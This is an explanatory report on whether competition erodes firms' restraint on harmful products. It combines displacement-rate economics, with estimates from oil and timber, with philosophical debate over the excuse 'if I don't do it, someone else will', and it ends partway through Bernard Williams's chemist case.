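# Whether competition erodes corporate restraint on harmful products

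## What the claim says and what would test it

Corporate restraint is a firm's choice to forgo profit by not making, selling or speeding up something harmful, or by making it safer than the law requires. Suppose a drug company sells a profitable painkiller that leaves some patients addicted, and four other companies sell close equivalents. The directors are considering whether to withdraw the drug. One objects that doctors would prescribe one of the other four instead, so the company would lose the income and just as many patients would become addicted.

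The director is making the replaceability claim, that a firm's restraint does not reduce harm, because rivals will cause the same harm. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) collects versions of it from firms and countries that sell weapons to dictators, bidders who bribe officials, banks that sell toxic products and doctors who overprescribe opioids. Farmers also argue that if they stopped caging animals, shoppers would buy cheaper and less humane meat from abroad. *Ethics and Markets* (Tirole, 2022), a set of lecture slides, puts the claim in everyday words: "If I don't do it, someone else will anyway".

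Montesquieu and other eighteenth-century writers credited commerce with building trust between strangers, while a tradition going back to Karl Marx blames markets for rewarding bad conduct. This report addresses the narrower question of how competition between firms affects their restraint on harmful products.

### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that someone else will do it often mean several things at once, and the same evidence cannot settle them all.

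As a statement about markets, the sentence is a forecast that if the drug company withdraws, its rivals' sales will rise by about as much as its own sales fall. The displacement rate is the share of a firm's withdrawn harmful output that other suppliers replace. If the company stops selling 100,000 packs a year and rivals sell 80,000 more, the rate is 80 percent, and patients take 20,000 fewer packs a year. The strict form of the replaceability claim is true only if the rate is 100 percent.

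The sentence becomes the replacement excuse when someone uses the replaceability claim to justify doing the harmful thing themselves. The excuse depends on a moral premise as well as a market fact. The premise is something like "nobody does wrong by causing harm that would have happened anyway", and sales figures cannot establish it.

People who argue that a firm may as well sell a harmful product because its competitors will often also assume that competition makes firms stop caring about harm, or stop acting on the care they have. This report calls that the erosion claim. Managers who still care but cannot afford to act on it would resume their restraint if the pressure eased, whereas managers who have stopped caring would not. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that trading in a market doesn't change people's values, so their work bears only on whether firms act on the care they have. Ponthière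 and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, doubt that assumption, at least for buyers. They point to psychological work suggesting that people in markets feel less guilt because they share it with others, take other people's trades as a sign that trading is acceptable, and pay more attention to money than to morals. They also describe how an industry can get worse without anyone's values changing, when less ethical suppliers drive out more ethical ones.

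The claims can be true or false separately. Even if rivals would replace every pack, the directors might still be wrong to sell the drug. A company with thin margins might cut its safety checks because it can't pay for them, even if rivals would replace very little. In a version of Dewatripont and Tirole's model where firms commit to their output in advance, rivals replace nothing, yet the predicted effect of competition on conduct is the same as in the version with replacement.

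### What the replacement story assumes

Dewatripont and Tirole identify three premises behind the claim that competition erodes restraint. First, suppliers must care somewhat about the harm but be unable to act on that concern without losing market share. Second, they must judge their actions by the ultimate consequences. Third, buyers must prefer the less ethical supplier's offer, so that scruples reduce a supplier's sales.

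A firm without concern about harm has no restraint for competition to erode. The premise about consequences matters more than it appears to, because a director who thinks that selling an addictive drug is wrong in itself does not need to know what rivals will do. Even for people who judge by consequences, much depends on which ones they count. In economic models, a consequentialist firm values both profit and the social effect of what it sells, in proportion to the quantity sold. Such a firm may count all addicted patients, in which case replacement matters a great deal, or only the patients who took its own drug, in which case a rival's extra sales change nothing. Dewatripont and Tirole call these two views broad and narrow bracketing, and they tie the replacement story to the broad one.

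As for the buyers, it is not obvious why anyone should want the harmful version. Dewatripont and Tirole give three reasons.

One is that the harm is an externality, an effect on people who are not party to the sale. The dictator gains from the weapons and the official from the bribe. A parent who wants a false vaccination certificate for a child will prefer a doctor willing to sign it, while other families bear the risk of infection.

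Another is poor self-control, where the product harms the buyer later. Dewatripont and Tirole model this with painkillers. Let *b* be the relief a pill brings and γ the harm from its side effects, which varies between patients and which only the doctor can see. The pill does good on balance when γ is less than *b*. But a patient who wants quick relief gives later suffering only a fraction β of its full weight. The patient therefore values the pill at *b* − βγ, which stays positive until γ reaches *b*/β. If *b* is 10 and β is one half, the doctor should stop prescribing once the harm exceeds 10, but the patient would favour a doctor who prescribes up to 20. Prescriptions in that range win the lenient doctor business and leave the patient worse off.

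The remaining reason is poor information. A firm that hides a product's flaws or advertises it misleadingly sells more than one that tells the truth, and its customers are worse off. The same is true of a firm whose cheap product is later found to need an expensive add-on.

One reason to distinguish these cases is that they call for different remedies. Honest labelling might help the misinformed buyer, but it would not stop the dictator, who already knows what the weapons are for.

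The premise about buyers is also incomplete, or at least needs broadening. Pollution and child labour usually don't attract customers in themselves, but they cut costs, as Tirole notes in his slides, and a firm with lower costs can charge less. Someone who buys the cheaper pair of shoes doesn't want a child to have made them and may not know that one did, but a firm that avoids child labour still loses the sale. The premise is also sometimes false. Buyers of fair-trade coffee pay extra because of how the supplier behaves, so scruples can attract customers in that market.

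### Which competition?

Economists measure the intensity of competition by how strongly a firm's sales respond to its price and quality relative to those of its rivals. Competition can intensify because new firms enter or because products become closer substitutes, so that customers switch for a smaller difference. It can also intensify because search becomes easier, for example when a website lists every seller's price. The drug company's directors should expect a fifth rival with no spare factory capacity to replace few additional sales, but four rivals whose pills any pharmacist may substitute could take over all the company's sales within weeks.

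The effect of competition also depends on whether firms can compete on price. Where prices can move, a careful firm may keep customers by charging less, if its margins allow it. Doctors on regulated fees, taxi drivers and notaries cannot do this, so they compete on what they offer for the fee, and being lax wins clients if that is what clients want. Evidence from a trade with set fees may therefore be a poor guide to one where prices are free, and vice versa.

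Firms also compete through new products. In a passage included in readings from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre in Colorado, the economist Joseph Schumpeter complained that his colleagues focused too much on price. He thought the competition that counted came from new goods and new technology, because it threatened the foundations of existing firms and not just their margins. A safety race is an extreme case, in which a developer gains by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. Restraint then slows the developer down, and a few months' delay may lose it the whole prize instead of a few points of market share. Replacement also works differently, because a rival that would have launched anyway may only change its launch date. Studies of shops, hospitals and shoe factories provide little direct evidence about such races.

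### The case for pessimism

The best-known early statement of the erosion claim is by the economist William Baumol, in *Perfect markets and easy virtue* (Baumol and Blackman, 1991), a short book of lectures. Ponthière and Stevens quote its central line, that "perfect market forms impose vice rather than virtue". Baumol has in mind a market with many sellers that newcomers can enter freely, where the price equals the lowest cost at which anyone can produce. If a firm in that market spends money on a good cause that neither lowers its costs nor brings in customers, a competitor that doesn't spend the money can undercut it. So a firm needs some market power to act virtuously, unless doing so is profitable, for instance because it serves as advertising or helps with hiring.

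The argument rests on the break-even constraint. A firm must cover its costs, which limits how much money it can give up for ethical reasons. *Why corporate purpose matters*, an essay in the Global Solutions Journal, describes two ways this constraint puts pressure on firms that pass up profit. They leave openings for profit-seeking entrants, and they start with a smaller financial cushion, so they are the first in danger when input prices jump or demand drops. Neither process requires managers to change their values.

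Shleifer (2004) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* In his account, a firm's owner cares about ethics but treats ethical conduct as a "normal good", meaning something people buy more of as their incomes rise. When a competitor cuts its costs by adopting a dubious practice, prices across the market fall. This lowers the owner's income, so he buys less ethical conduct, even if the firm is nowhere near bankruptcy.

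Shleifer gives five examples. A manufacturer that hires children can cut its prices, and its competitors follow or lose business. An importer who bribes a customs official to waive a tariff gains a similar advantage over an honest one. The other three examples concern rivalry for something other than customers. During the technology bubble, shareholders bid for executives who were good at talking up the share price, which pushed up pay, and firms inflated their reported earnings to raise capital cheaply or avoid a takeover. Universities, competing for professors and students, went into commercial sport, research and online teaching to make money. Shleifer does not claim that all of this does harm on balance. He argues that child labour may be better than the alternative for a family facing hunger, and that some bribes get small businesses past unreasonable rules.

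The examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how much of the misconduct it explains. Shleifer argues that competition causes some of the misconduct that commentators usually blame on greed, but his evidence often fits both explanations. Companies tended to report flattering earnings just before they made acquisitions, which fits his argument, and just before their executives exercised stock options, which looks a lot like greed. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, is also hard to explain by competition. Dewatripont and Tirole describe a family-owned company that grew hugely profitable through deceptive marketing, so falling income can hardly have driven it to cut corners.

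Shleifer himself is optimistic about the long run. He hopes that competition will make societies richer, and that richer societies will pay for more ethical conduct, enforce their laws better and hold less parochial views of what is ethical. He does not expect customers to punish bad firms, since in the short run people want cheaper shoes. He expects moral pressure to work mainly on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, which has a valuable name.

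Others doubt that the careful firm is at such a disadvantage. The economist Robert Frank argues that many people like dealing with responsible firms even when they know their own purchase changes nothing, and that such firms more easily win the trust of employees, customers and other companies. *The stakeholder corporation and social welfare* (Fleurbaey and Ponthière, 2022) takes an intermediate position. In its model, competition favours firms that maximise profit over firms that look after everyone they deal with, unless customers or suppliers have ethical preferences. The paper also cites empirical studies in which firms with broader aims sometimes do as well as ordinary ones, or better. Baumol and his critics therefore disagree less about logic than about how many buyers and workers care about responsible conduct, and how much they will give up for it.

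### What would count as evidence

The way to test the replaceability claim is to measure total harm after a firm withdraws. The claim holds in that market if rivals' sales rise by as much as the firm gave up and their product is no safer. It fails to the extent that total sales fall and stay down. The comparison must be with what would have happened if the firm had stayed, since demand may already have been shrinking, and it must cover enough time for rivals to build capacity. Sales figures alone are not enough because of leakage, the movement of a harmful activity to other operators, especially less careful ones, after a firm leaves it. Where leakage occurs, harm can rise even as sales fall.

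Such figures could not establish the replacement excuse, but they could narrow it. At a displacement rate of 80 percent, a fifth of the firm's harm would not have happened without the firm, so the excuse does not cover that fifth. The firm is pivotal for that part, meaning that its choice alone can change the outcome. The rest depends on moral argument about whether the principle behind the excuse still looks acceptable in cases where everyone agrees on the facts. One can also check whether a firm is sincere. Tirole suggests that the excuse may be an instance of "moral wiggle room", the use of flimsy situational excuses for doing what one wanted to do anyway. If a company cites its rivals' behaviour in one country but sells the same product in another where it has no rivals, it probably wasn't acting on the excuse, though this would not show that the principle is wrong.

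Testing the erosion claim requires a change in competition that comes from outside the firms, such as a trade opening or the end of a licensing rule. Finding more misconduct in crowded industries is not enough, because those industries may differ in other ways, including in who chooses to work there. Researchers would have to follow the same firms through the change. If those firms behave worse, competition has altered their conduct, and how they behave if the pressure later eases can help show whether their values eroded too. If each firm behaves as before but the careful ones close, the industry's conduct has worsened through selection.

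A finding from one market, whether of a strong effect or none, would not settle the claim in general. Dewatripont and Tirole expect little relation between competition and ethics where prices are free and firms can cover their costs. Where prices are fixed, they expect competition to harm ethics if buyers want the worse version, as with unneeded opioids at a set fee, and to improve ethics if buyers prefer the better version. Anyone testing the claim has to establish how prices are set and what buyers want before the results can count as evidence for or against it.

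## How much of a firm's withdrawn output its rivals replace

When the drug company stops selling its painkiller, its customers look for the same relief elsewhere. If rivals can serve all of them at the old price, they replace all of the withdrawn output. If they can't, the price rises, which makes it worthwhile for rivals to produce more and leads some buyers to do without. The displacement rate depends on the relative size of these two responses.

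### A market with many sellers

Economists measure the two responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *S*, is the percentage by which rivals raise their output when the price rises by one percent. It is high when rivals have idle machines and can hire staff and buy materials at steady cost, and low when each extra unit costs more to make than the last. The elasticity of demand, *D*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. Strictly, *D* is negative, but the minus sign is dropped here. It is high when buyers have good substitutes, and low when they badly need the product or someone else pays for it.

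Suppose a small firm withdraws *q* units from a market of *Q* units, and the price rises by a small fraction *x*. Rivals then sell *SxQ* more units and buyers purchase *DxQ* fewer, where *S* is the elasticity of rivals' supply and *D* is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. The price stops rising when these two amounts add up to the withdrawn output, so *SxQ* + *DxQ* = *q*. Rivals therefore replace a share *S*/(*S* + *D*) of the withdrawn output, called the displacement rate, and total sales fall by *q* × *D*/(*S* + *D*). Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same expression for crude oil.

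If *S* = 2 and *D* = 0.5, rivals replace 2/2.5, or 80 percent, of the withdrawn packs, and total sales fall by the other 20 percent of those packs. The replacement rate depends only on the ratio of the elasticities, so it would still be 80 percent with *S* = 0.2 and *D* = 0.05, though the price would have to rise ten times as far. When the two elasticities are equal, rivals replace half.

The formula gives 100 percent only if rivals can expand at constant cost, so *S* is infinite and the price never has to rise, or if buyers will pay any price, so *D* is zero. Supporters of oil drilling in the United States have argued that replacement is complete, which they call "perfect substitution". Prest and colleagues reply that neither condition is plausible for oil. The conditions are more plausible for some other products. A half-idle tablet factory may be able to make another million pills at nearly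 the same cost each, and a patient whose insurer pays the bill hardly notices the price. A displacement rate near 100 percent is therefore possible, but anyone who claims one should be able to say which condition roughly holds.

A large firm's withdrawal raises the price more than a small firm's does, and so drives away more buyers. *Leakage Effects from Restrictions in Timber Supply* (2025), a study of Swedish forestry, adjusts for this with the formula *S*/(*S* + *D*(1 + φ)), where φ is the withdrawn output divided by everyone else's output. The correction is small unless the firm dominates its market. If the firm had a fifth of the market, φ would be 0.25 and the rate in the example would drop from 80 to 76 percent.

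### When the rivals' version is worse

Each unit the firm withdraws removes that unit's harm but adds the harm of a rival's unit multiplied by the displacement rate. Total harm therefore rises if a rival's unit is more harmful than the firm's by a factor greater than one divided by the displacement rate. At 80 percent displacement, that factor is 1.25, so if the other painkillers are 30 percent more dangerous per pack, the company's withdrawal hurts patients overall, even though they take fewer pills. At 50 percent, the rivals' product would have to be more than twice as harmful for total harm to rise.

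Prest and colleagues' central estimate is that other producers replace about 56 percent of withdrawn oil, so a withdrawal raises emissions only if the replacement oil causes more than about 1.8 times as much greenhouse gas per barrel. Oil from Canada's tar sands causes about 650 kilograms per barrel over its whole life, against a world average of 520. That is only about 1.35 times the 480 kilograms for European oil, the cleanest of their regional averages. They estimate that closing down a barrel of tar-sands production cuts emissions by about 350 kilograms if average oil replaces it, and by 280 if other tar-sands oil does. Emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of their 1.5 million simulations, which varied both the elasticities and the source of the replacement oil.

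A full account would also include what buyers who leave the market use instead, since that may cause harm too. A driver who switches from petrol to an electric car still causes emissions at the power station, at roughly a quarter to a third of the petrol car's rate per mile. A patient who cannot get a painkiller may turn to a more harmful drug.

### A market with a few firms

So far the sellers have taken the market price as given. But when five companies share a market, each knows that its own output affects the price and holds some back to keep the price up. In the standard model, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses its most profitable quantity given what the others produce.

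Suppose the price of a pack in dollars is 100 minus the number of packs sold, in thousands, and each pack costs $40 to make. With five firms, each sells 10,000 packs at $50. If one leaves, the other four expand to 12,000 each and the price rises to $52. Total sales drop from 50,000 to 48,000, so the rivals replace 8,000 of the 10,000 withdrawn packs, or four fifths. With only two firms, each sells 20,000 packs. If one leaves, the other expands to 30,000 and replaces half of the withdrawn packs.

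*Horizontal Mergers* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1990) analyses how firms outside a merger change their output when the merging firms cut theirs, and the same algebra applies to a firm that cuts output out of conscience. Georgiadis points out in *Welfare Analysis of Horizontal Mergers*, a set of lecture notes, that with straight-line demand and constant unit costs, each rival raises its output by exactly as much as total output falls. In a market of *n* firms, if total output falls by *T*, the *n* − 1 rivals together add (*n* − 1)*T*. The original cut is the sum of the two, *nT*, so rivals replace (*n* − 1)/*n* of it.

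Rivals in this example can expand at constant cost, so in a market with many sellers they would replace all of the withdrawn output. Here they replace only part of it, to keep some of the price increase. With ten firms, rivals replace 90 percent, and the share approaches 100 percent as more firms enter. Competition can therefore make restraint less effective without changing anyone's values or putting anyone under financial pressure.

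If several firms withdraw together, the share of their output that rivals replace depends only on how many firms don't join them. By the same algebra, *m* outsiders replace *m*/(*m* + 1) of the joint cut, so if four of the five drug companies withdraw, the fifth replaces only half. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz 2009) studies a similar case, in which a carbon price covers only some firms in an industry. It finds that the uncovered firms replace at least half of the lost output when the demand curve is straight or bows outward. Replacement tends to be higher when firms compete on price and can be much lower when their products differ strongly.

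### Making the product safer instead

A firm can show restraint by making a product less harmful instead of selling less of it. Rivals then have output to replace only if the change reduces the firm's sales.

Suppose the drug company adds a safeguard that cuts the harm from each pack by 20 percent, and the extra cost loses it 10 percent of its customers. It now sells 90 percent as many packs, each 80 percent as harmful, so the harm from its own packs falls by 28 percent. If rivals replace 80 percent of the lost sales with packs as harmful as the company's old ones, they add back 8 percent of the original harm. They have undone 29 percent of the improvement (8/28), although their displacement rate for packs is still 80 percent.

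Ritz found such a gap when he applied his model to sheet steel under the European Union's carbon market. If the regulated steelmakers could cut emissions only by producing less, increases elsewhere would offset about 75 percent of the reduction. If they could also cut emissions per tonne by nearly 20 percent, the offset would fall to between 25 and 30 percent. An objection to withdrawing a product therefore does not necessarily apply to making it safer.

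### Barriers and delay

Rivals replace less of a cut when their unit costs rise with output. For the Cournot model with straight-line demand, Georgiadis's notes give the size of each rival's response as *b*/(*b* + *k*), where *b* is the amount by which one more unit lowers the price and *k* is the amount by which it raises the cost of the next unit. If *k* equals *b*, each rival responds half as strongly as it would with constant unit costs, and four rivals replace two thirds of a cut instead of four fifths. If *k* is three times *b*, they replace half. If their factories are full, they replace nothing until they build more.

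Scarce skill has a similar effect. If only a few chemists can make the drug, rivals cannot grow without them, though they may be able to hire the withdrawing company's chemists, just as they may be able to buy its plant. A patent limits who may make the drug. If it covers the only effective treatment, nobody can replace the withdrawn packs until it expires, but it makes little difference if four other patented drugs treat the same pain.

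*The impact on domestic and global markets* modelled a ban on log exports from the American Pacific Northwest, many of which went to Asia. In the model, the importing countries made up only 15 percent of the lost trade by cutting more of their own timber and buying elsewhere, because few other countries had logs to sell. Russia might have filled more of the gap, but there was no record from which to predict its response.

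Most such barriers are temporary, but withdrawal still prevents harm while they last. Suppose the drug injures 1,000 patients a year and rivals need time to build capacity. They replace none of the withdrawn output in the first year, half in the second and all of it from the third year on. The withdrawal prevents 1,500 injuries, 1,000 in the first year and 500 in the second. Averaged over ten years, the displacement rate is 85 percent, but a director who looked only at the third year would put it at 100 percent and overlook the injuries prevented earlier.

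If a firm withholds a product not yet on sale, the delay runs from the day it would have launched to the day a rival does. A firm with a six-month technical lead, whether in drugs or AI, can therefore delay the product by at most six months. Postponing a one-time, irreversible harm gives people more time without it and perhaps time to prepare. The delay also postpones any benefits of the product, and that loss counts against the gains.

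Rivals may replace a firm's withdrawn output only temporarily. In a model by the economist Harold Hotelling, owners of a fixed stock of a resource eventually sell all of it. If one owner shuts a field permanently, the price rises and the others sell sooner, but their total sales stay the same, so in the long run they replace none of the lost output. Prest and colleagues reject this model for oil, arguing that it has little empirical support and that some oil may never be extracted because of cheap alternatives.

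### Estimates from oil and timber

Displacement is hard to observe directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more, no record connects the two events. So researchers usually estimate the elasticities and calculate the displacement rate from them.

Prest and colleagues collected 21 published estimates of how buyers respond to the price of oil and nine of how producers do, favouring long-run estimates. They halved the estimates based on petrol prices, since crude oil makes up only about half the price at the pump. The averages were 0.33 for demand and 0.42 for supply, which implies that rivals replace 0.42/0.75, or 56 percent, of withdrawn output.

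Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, studied 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019, comparing the same companies' activity in countries with different taxes. A tax increase of one percentage point cut spending on exploration by 2.6 percent but had no detectable effect on output from existing conventional fields. The researchers put these responses into a model of the world oil market and simulated a 20-point surcharge in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the simulation, producers elsewhere replaced 16 to 37 percent of the lost output in the first five years and 58 to 82 percent by the end of the century, as new exploration turned into new fields. Over the whole period, they replaced 47 to 73 percent. The ranges are wide mainly because it is uncertain how far buyers would cut back.

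Replacement need not grow with time, however. *Leakage Effects from Restrictions in Timber Supply* put the rate for Swedish wood at 24 to 77 percent, depending on the type of wood and the time allowed, and generally found it lower in the long run. That decline is partly a product of the method, because the long-run figures allow buyers more time to adjust but, for lack of data, do not allow most suppliers more. Most of the earlier estimates the study lists for other countries lie between about 55 and 90 percent, though some modelled cases in the Nordic countries reach 100 or slightly more. Murray, McCarl and Lee found rates from under 10 to over 90 percent for American programmes that store carbon in forests, depending on the activity and the region.

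The US government, a large seller of timber, sharply reduced sales from its western forests from the late 1980s. *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets* (Wear and Murray, 2004) used a statistical model of the market to isolate the effect. Producers in the southern United States and Canada sold more, and lumber cost roughly 15 percent more in the mid-1990s than it otherwise would have. If these rivals could have expanded at constant cost, the price would not have risen. Unless builders ignored the price entirely, they used less wood, which means rivals replaced only part of the withdrawn timber.

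Given these estimates, a reasonable starting guess is that rivals replace at least half of the withdrawn output of a widely traded commodity. The estimates are weaker evidence about a single company's branded drug, because oil and timber from different sources are close substitutes, and governments made most of the cuts studied, on a scale few firms could match.

### The same arithmetic for buyers

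Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show that when a buyer cuts back, the price falls slightly and other buyers purchase more, offsetting *D*/(*S* + *D*) of the cut. They call this dampening. With *S* = 2 and *D* = 0.5, other buyers take up 20 percent of what a conscientious buyer gives up, and total sales fall by the remaining 80 percent. When a seller withdraws output from the same market, rivals replace 80 percent of it and total sales fall by only 20 percent. Rivals' ability to expand easily therefore makes a seller's withdrawal nearly useless but a buyer's abstention effective. So a company that defends its sales by arguing that rivals could expand at will also gives its customers good reason to think that a boycott would reduce harm.

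Their analysis also implies that even one person can affect a market. If one buyer in a million stops buying, the price falls very slightly, but the other buyers all face that lower price, and their combined response is comparable in size to the original cut. A small seller's withdrawal works the same way, except that it raises the price slightly.

Dampening weakens the motive to hold back. In the model, even buyers who care about the harm as much as society does still buy too much, because each counts only the harm that their own abstention would prevent. Beliefs about replacement can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a clean and a dirty product work equally well, and everyone expects everyone else to buy whichever is cheaper. A buyer who switches to the clean product then expects only to push someone else to the dirty one, so has no reason to pay extra, and all buyers act as if they did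 not care about the harm.

In October 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American consumers about whether changing their own consumption would change the total. One question asked what would happen to world fuel consumption if the respondent permanently used 200 gallons a year instead of 400. Others covered meat, flights, electricity, clothing and coffee. On average, 38 percent expected total consumption to change by less than their own, and most of those expected no change at all. Another 54 percent expected it to change by exactly as much. When respondents explained their answers, only a quarter gave a reason for a reduced effect, and most of that quarter said they were too small to matter. Only a few described the price mechanism. Many people therefore believe that restraint gets replaced, but few of them seem to have reached that belief through the reasoning that would justify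 it.

Survey respondents also said how much they would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm, such as carbon emissions or low wages, both when this lowered the world total and when it did not. Half would pay only if it lowered the total. Another 19 percent would pay just as much either way.

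## Whether "someone else will do it" excuses the firm

Defenders of arms exports use the replacement excuse quite openly. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, recounts an allegation that Prince Charles once defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that someone else would sell the weapons if Britain didn't. Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, made a similar argument. Step by step, the excuse is:

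1. The harm will occur whatever the firm does.
2. An act that changes no outcome is not wrong on account of that outcome.
3. So the firm may make the sale and keep the profit.

The first step is rarely completely true, since rivals usually replace only part of what a firm withdraws. But suppose the drug company's four rivals would sell every pack it gave up, with the same side effects. The excuse then depends on the second step.

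The philosopher Jonathan Glover pointed out in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) that the same reasoning would excuse a contract killer or a police torturer, since someone else can always be found to do the job. Few people would accept that conclusion, but Glover thought the argument was very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

### Shares and differences

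One reply is that each company bears a share of the blame. If five companies sell equal amounts and 5,000 patients become addicted, each is responsible for 1,000 of them, whatever its rivals would have done.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed why people should not choose an act by their share of the benefit a group produces. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising floodwater, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four volunteers are ready. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each person's share is twenty lives, so counting shares favours joining, even though the miners would be saved anyway and the ten others would die. Parfit concluded that the harm or benefit of an act is the difference it makes compared with what would otherwise have happened. By that measure,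 a drug company harms nobody by selling its product if rivals would replace every pack it withheld.

Another familiar reply is to ask "what if everyone did that?" Glover discusses an objection by the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the description of "that" must include everything that affects the consequences. The question then becomes what would happen if every chemist worked on weapons whenever an equally able chemist would otherwise do the work, and the answer is that nothing would change. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description gives a different answer, but a dangerous one, because a country that disarms on the grounds that the world would be better if all countries did may be the only one to disarm.

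### What several firms do together

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. If we measure harm by the difference each act makes, neither gunman harms him, because the other shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If any one of the five drug companies could supply every patient, that group is all five, and none of them can excuse itself by saying the others would have supplied the drug.

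Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubted that this settles what a single member should do. The five companies may have a duty to stop, but one board doesn't control the other four, and its own duties may conflict with the group's. Also, both gunmen fire, whereas a rival that would enter the market only if the company left has done nothing yet, so it is odd to count it among those who harm the patients.

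Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a rough draft, argues that each act can be judged on its own, given what the person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each man attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because his agreement made the other's shot more likely. The remaining case is the closest to the drug market: each expects the other to fire, but they have no agreement. Holding fire can't make things worse for the victim, and it saves him if the other man also holds fire, so even a slight chance that the other man will do so is a reason not to shoot.

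If the drug injures 1,000 patients a year and the directors see a 2 percent chance that no rival would fill the gap, continuing to sell it causes an expected 20 extra injuries a year. The excuse holds only if they are certain that a rival would step in, and few forecasts of a competitor's behaviour are that good. Parfit allowed that the verdict can change when holding back would require a serious sacrifice and achieve nothing, so a board may still weigh those 20 injuries against the cost of withdrawal.

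Each of the five boards can truthfully say that the others would supply its patients if it stopped, but only because the others are ready to act on the same excuse. If all five stopped, none of them could use the excuse, since the first to resume would bring the harm back. It is therefore fair to ask what each board has done to change its forecast, even if the forecast is true. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that a person who has done the best he could, given what others did, may still have failed if he could have persuaded them all to do something better. A company that says it sells an addictive drug only because its rivals do should welcome a law that binds all five, and its regret is hard to believe if it lobbies against one.

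### Small chances and spare capacity

People often confuse the replacement excuse with the idea that one contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers that idea with a story about a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every one of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each imperceptible harm counts as a fraction of the total harm.

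Kagan gave a different answer for cases with a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. So for a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold, each purchase causes, on average, one more chicken to be raised and slaughtered, just as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

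*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) rejected this reliance on expected effects. Supply chains contain buffers, such as stock that shops would throw away anyway, and someone who knows about them may be confident that one purchase is nowhere near a threshold. The chance of triggering an order could then be far below one in 25. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Julia Nefsky is also sceptical, because these arguments depend on either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. Parfit had already defended taking small chances seriously when the stakes are high. If there were enough reactors with enough parts, a nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe would soon cause one.

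*When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) responds to the point about buffers by arguing that they would defeat the group's reason to abstain as well as the individual's. If the buffer would absorb a thousand people's abstention, those thousand have no more reason to abstain together than each has alone.

For a seller, the buffer is rivals' spare capacity. A board that knows of a half-empty factory nearby can be fairly sure that its own small withdrawal will achieve nothing. Even a joint withdrawal by all the conscientious firms will achieve nothing if rivals have enough spare capacity to replace the lost supply. If they don't, the board has to consider how likely the other conscientious firms are to withdraw too.

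Appealing to expected effects is a good answer to a firm that thinks it is too small to matter. The answer fails if competitors reliably replace every pack the firm withdraws, because the expected effect of withdrawing is then zero.

### Harm passed on through prices

A withdrawal also raises the price, so patients who need the painkiller pay more for it and the remaining sellers earn more. Philosophers have recently argued about whether such price effects matter morally. *Market Harms and Market Benefits* (Wilkinson, 2022) uses the example of quinoa, a staple grain in Peru and Bolivia. As shoppers in rich countries took it up, its price rose from $350 a tonne to a peak of $2,770, and few local people could still afford it. Wilkinson argues that harms of this kind matter when they fall on the world's poor.

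Endörfer makes a related argument in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?* The principle holds that preventing harm to others can justify interfering with someone's conduct. Endörfer says its supporters must either treat market harms like other harms or stop applying it to many harms outside markets. In *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, Kogelmann and Carroll (2024) reply that both arguments fail and that harms passed on through prices are not a moral concern.

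If Wilkinson is right, a drug company thinking of withdrawing should give weight to poor patients who could no longer afford treatment. That is a real argument against some withdrawals, but it differs from the replacement excuse, because those patients would lose nothing if other firms fully replaced the supply at the old price. The critics' view also does little to excuse an arms dealer whose extra rifles lower the price, so that a regime buys more of them and shoots more people. Although this harm comes about through a lower price, the victims lose more than purchasing power.

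### What else a refusal changes

Even if rivals would cause all the harm that a firm avoids, its refusal may have other effects. Glover considered a scientist deciding whether to work on chemical weapons. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

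Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover called them spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, where each sale weakens confidence and prompts more sales. One firm's exit might start a spiral if it made the trade look disreputable and so encouraged a second firm to leave.

Glover didn't think side effects would always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody and may badly need the salary. An unknown supplier in a trade nobody watches is in a similar position.

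### Integrity and complicity

Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) contains the best-known case of this kind. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such research, the colleague replies that it will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would work faster.

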